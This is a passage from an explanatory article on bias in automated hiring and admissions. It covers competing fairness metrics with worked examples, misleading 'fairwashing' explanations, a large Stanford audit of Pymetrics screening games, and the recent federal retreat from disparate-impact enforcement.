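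Gilbert's assurance that the program treats all attributes equally could also encourage the neutrality fallacy. Franglen's program was biased even though it applied the same rules to every applicant. Reproducible decisions make bias easier to prove, as the commission found when it examined Franglen's code, but only if someone checks for it.

The most serious entry point for bias is still the first screening, which people do. If 10 members of a group deserve to qualify and biased readers pass only five, Applications Quest cannot restore the other five. Its difference index wouldn't show the loss, because the program calculates the index only from the people who passed.

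## What would make such a system fair and open to audit?

A reviewer would need to see the rejected applications to discover that biased readers had passed only five of those ten people. Richardson and Gilbert want organizations to give internal and external reviewers open access to their data, models and procedures. This is one of their many recommendations, most of which they gathered from other researchers' work, including interviews with people who build AI systems. The recommendations reflect what the field was asking for in 2021 more than Gilbert's personal opinions, though their emphasis on designing tools with the people who use them matches the rest of his work.

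Richardson and Gilbert address most of their recommendations to fairness researchers, who develop the tests and tools. Practitioners, the engineers and data scientists who build the systems, had told interviewers that academic tools took a lot of work to fit into their projects and often measured the wrong things. Some felt overwhelmed by the tools or unqualified to use them. Richardson and Gilbert want researchers to design the tools with practitioners, write guides for particular fields, and help engineers explain the trade-offs to their managers.

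Organizations have to make the decisions that engineers can't make alone, such as which groups to consider and how much bias to tolerate. The review also recommends that they tell the public about systems that may affect their lives, reward employees who find bias, and reject a system that turns out to be harmful. The rewards matter because some engineers, according to the review, thought raising ethical problems could damage their careers.

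Practitioners should think about fairness from the start of a project, because bias becomes harder to remove once a system is running and its own decisions feed back into the data. For example, a firm building a resume screener would ask whether its past staff ratings are a fair target before training on them. The review advises making small fixes between releases rather than solving everything at once. This is practical but leaves known problems in place for a while, and the review doesn't explain how to tell which flaws can wait and which should stop a launch.

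### Toolkits and checklists

A toolkit is software that measures bias and sometimes reduces it. One example in the review is Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, which finds disparities but doesn't correct them. An employer could load its screening decisions along with each applicant's race and sex, and Aequitas would compare the groups and color-code them by whether the gaps exceeded a set threshold.

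Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, which practitioners helped design, lists questions and tasks for six stages of a project: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. Teams can therefore use it to identify problems before there are any decisions to measure.

Many toolkits need data on race or sex that practitioners don't have, and people who tried checklists often found them overwhelming.

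### Three tests that disagree

Even with the right data, an employer has to decide what to measure. A fairness metric is a numerical test of whether a system treats groups or individuals fairly, and Richardson and Gilbert cite surveys that count 10, 19 and 20 of them. One survey groups the metrics into three families called independence, separation and sufficiency.

In the definitions below, A is an applicant's group, Y is whether the applicant is really qualified, and R is the system's decision. ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and | means "given".

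- **Independence (A ⊥ R):** the system selects the same share of each group.
- **Separation (R ⊥ A | Y):** qualified people have the same chance of selection whatever their group, and so do unqualified people.
- **Sufficiency (Y ⊥ A | R):** the selected people are equally likely to be qualified whatever their group, and so are the rejected people.

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a training program. Fifty people in the first group are qualified, and 25 in the second. The table compares three ways of selecting applicants, with the first group's figure before the slash and the second group's after it.

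| Test | What it compares | Perfect selection | Best 40 from each group | Lottery for 80 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Applicants selected | 50% / 25% | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% |
| Separation | Qualified people selected | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 40% / 40% |
| Separation | Unqualified people selected | 0% / 0% | 0% / 20% | 40% / 40% |
| Sufficiency | Selected people who are qualified | 100% / 100% | 100% / 63% | 50% / 25% |
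| Sufficiency | Rejected people who are qualified | 0% / 0% | 17% / 0% | 50% / 25% |

Perfect selection takes every qualified person and nobody else. It meets separation and sufficiency but fails independence, because the first group gets twice as many places. Taking 40 from each group meets independence, but it turns away 10 qualified people from the first group and accepts 15 unqualified people from the second, so it fails separation and sufficiency. The lottery gives the average result of drawing 80 names at random. It meets independence and separation, even though it ignores qualifications.

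No method can satisfy both independence and sufficiency as long as the groups differ in the share of people who are qualified. Somebody has to choose between them, and Richardson and Gilbert report that practitioners who know little about fairness research usually make that choice. Richardson and Gilbert call it a political choice because any metric favors one view of fairness over another.

The perfect column also depends on who decided that only 25 people in the second group were qualified. If biased readers had overlooked another 25 qualified people, a system that copied their judgments, as the one at St George's did, would still score perfectly on separation and sufficiency.

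Testing one trait at a time can also miss disparities. Imagine 50 applicants each from white men, white women, Black men and Black women. An employer picks 10 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 10 Black women. The employer has selected 40% of each race and 40% of each sex, but white women were three times as likely to be selected as Black women.

Gilbert's claim that Applications Quest gives no attribute preference doesn't correspond to any of the three tests. Everyone in the program's pool counts as qualified, so it passes sufficiency automatically, and separation becomes the same test as independence. Because the program favors rarity, it could fail independence even with equal weights.

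### What an explanation can hide

Richardson and Gilbert recommend explanations of a system's decisions as a way to find bias, but they also describe research in which such explanations were manipulated. Leaving out the features that users would object to from explanations of an opaque model raised users' trust nearly tenfold. In another study, practitioners greatly overestimated what a fairness toolkit could do, and trusted it partly because it had charts and was publicly available.

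*Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021), which Gilbert co-wrote, lists nine features that an explanation tool should have if it is to reveal bias. Gilbert and his co-authors tested four tools on models trained with data from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. IBM's AI Explainability 360 had six of the nine features. LIME, which explains a single decision by changing the input slightly and watching the output, had three. The other two tools had two each.

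None of the four tools let users mark a sensitive attribute such as race and examine its effect on the model. The simplest tool, a list of the weights in a statistical model, showed that being African American was among the strongest influences on a "high risk" label, but only because race was an explicit input. Alikhademi and colleagues warn that a user could easily have missed race's influence if it had come in through a proxy. They call explanations that mislead people into trusting a biased model "fairwashing."

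Their scoring checked only whether each tool had a feature, not how well the feature worked, and it is of little use for judging tools released since. The underlying problem remains. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that a model can pass every standard test on its decisions and still reach those decisions unfairly. A lender might approve two groups at the same rate, for example, but judge one on income and the other on neighborhood. Popoola and Sheppard propose that people who are alike in every relevant way should get the same kinds of explanation whatever their group. An auditor would therefore need access to the model as well as a record of its decisions.

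### Four million job applications

The largest independent test of deployed hiring algorithms shows that an audit's findings can depend heavily on how the auditor adds up the results. The test concerns Pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Its own bias-testing tool, Audit-AI, is among the toolkits listed in the 2021 review. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analyzed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

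Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. It recommended about 58% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

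Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule, a guideline that federal agencies have used since 1978. The rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the gap is also too large to attribute to chance. The rule is a looser version of independence, so the perfect selection in the earlier example would fail it with a ratio of 0.5.

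Pymetrics passed across all positions combined. It recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9. The company's researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier pooled analysis.

The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them, meaning that the positions failed both parts of the rule. That figure is corrected for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests; the uncorrected figure is 17.6%. Among positions with enough data on each group, 5.3% showed adverse impact against Asian applicants and 0.5% against white applicants.

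Pooling results across jobs can hide racial gaps. Suppose a system recommends 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the combined rate is 60% for both groups. At Pymetrics the gaps rarely ran in opposite directions, so pooling more likely hid them because many positions with small gaps diluted the ones with large gaps.

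The positions that failed received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. That figure includes every application to those positions, not just any the algorithm wrongly rejected. If those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone through, about 7% of all applications from Black applicants in the analysis. The equivalent shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320 applications.

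A failed test also doesn't prove illegal discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, or whether a fairer model would have worked equally well for the employers. About 60% of applicants had no race on record. The researchers also note in a Stanford summary, *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, that the data end in 2022 and come from games, while newer tools use language models.

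Pymetrics let the researchers use its data but had no power to edit or veto their findings. Its current owner, Harver, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

The study gives strong reason to audit each job separately. A fair result in sales doesn't help an applicant for an engineering job, and federal guidelines already apply the test job by job. Small employers will struggle to do this, though. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race, and a single vacancy may never attract that many. Small employers could combine several rounds of hiring for the same job to get more data without mixing different jobs.

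The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than chance would predict. Even a careful audit of each job would miss this. Pymetrics reuses game results for up to 330 days, so someone who applies to several of its clients isn't reassessed each time. The researchers found no such excess over chance in an earlier experiment, in which other economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies.

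Gilbert's capacity issue, a shortage of places, can't explain why every employer would refuse the same person. Only an auditor with data from many employers could detect this pattern.

### Has the gap closed since 2021?

Gilbert told The Independent Florida Alligator in 2026 that the divide between fairness researchers and practitioners had changed little since the review came out. Two recent surveys of the research support the view that a large gap remains.

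*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) examined 95 studies. In 82, every author worked at a university or research center, and the other 13 were collaborations between academics and companies. Eleven studies described technology in or near real use, while 50 were at an early stage, such as a proof of concept or a laboratory test. Only six dealt with defining the problem, the step where the 2021 review recommended that practitioners begin.

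In *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, two other University of Florida researchers, Hashky and Ragan (2026), examined 100 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that proposed ways to reduce bias. Only two of the papers included a test of their solution in real use. Hashky and Ragan attribute this partly to the time and coordination such tests take, and to pressure on researchers to publish quickly.

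Neither survey measured the gap in 2021 and again later, so they can't confirm that little has changed. They also count publications, so a company that uses a fairness toolkit every day without writing about it wouldn't appear in either. Hashky and Ragan excluded papers that only detected bias or audited for it.

Pymetrics does not fit well with the idea that the main problem is getting research into practice. It had built its own audit tool, tried to remove bias from every model, and published its results. More tools would not have helped much, because the disparities were visible in data it already had, but it needed someone to ask for the results for each job.

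### Who has to check?

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. It has had limited effect, according to research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, because employers have discretion over whether it applies to them. In its guidance, the city also appears to tell auditors to pool a vendor's data from several employers. Pymetrics passed the four-fifths rule when its data were pooled this way.

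Federal agencies have been retreating from disparate-impact cases, which don't require proof of intent. In the opinion piece *The Trump Administration's War on 'DEI' Will Enable AI-Powered Job Discrimination*, Sethi (2025) writes that the administration withdrew Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidance that had encouraged employers to audit AI tools routinely. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that steered agencies away from enforcing disparate-impact rules.

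The retreat went further in 2026, when the Justice Department concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional, according to *US federal*, a bulletin from the law firm DLA Piper. The firm still advises employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact. The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. The agency argued that bringing such cases without evidence of intent exceeded its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

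The EEOC is also moving to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines. In July, the EEOC voted to propose ending the demographic reports that large employers file on their staff (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). Those reports give the government a partial view of who gets hired.

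Applicants can still sue under Title VII. In a case against the software company Workday, a federal judge in California dismissed claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let disparate-impact claims over its screening software proceed. But private cases are hard to build without data, because a rejected applicant normally knows about only one refusal. If the government investigates less, applicants will depend more on outside reviewers having the access that the 2021 review calls for.

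Gilbert took no position on audit laws or federal enforcement in his comments to the Alligator. The review recommends that organizations open their systems to outside reviewers, but makes no recommendation on whether lawmakers should require it.
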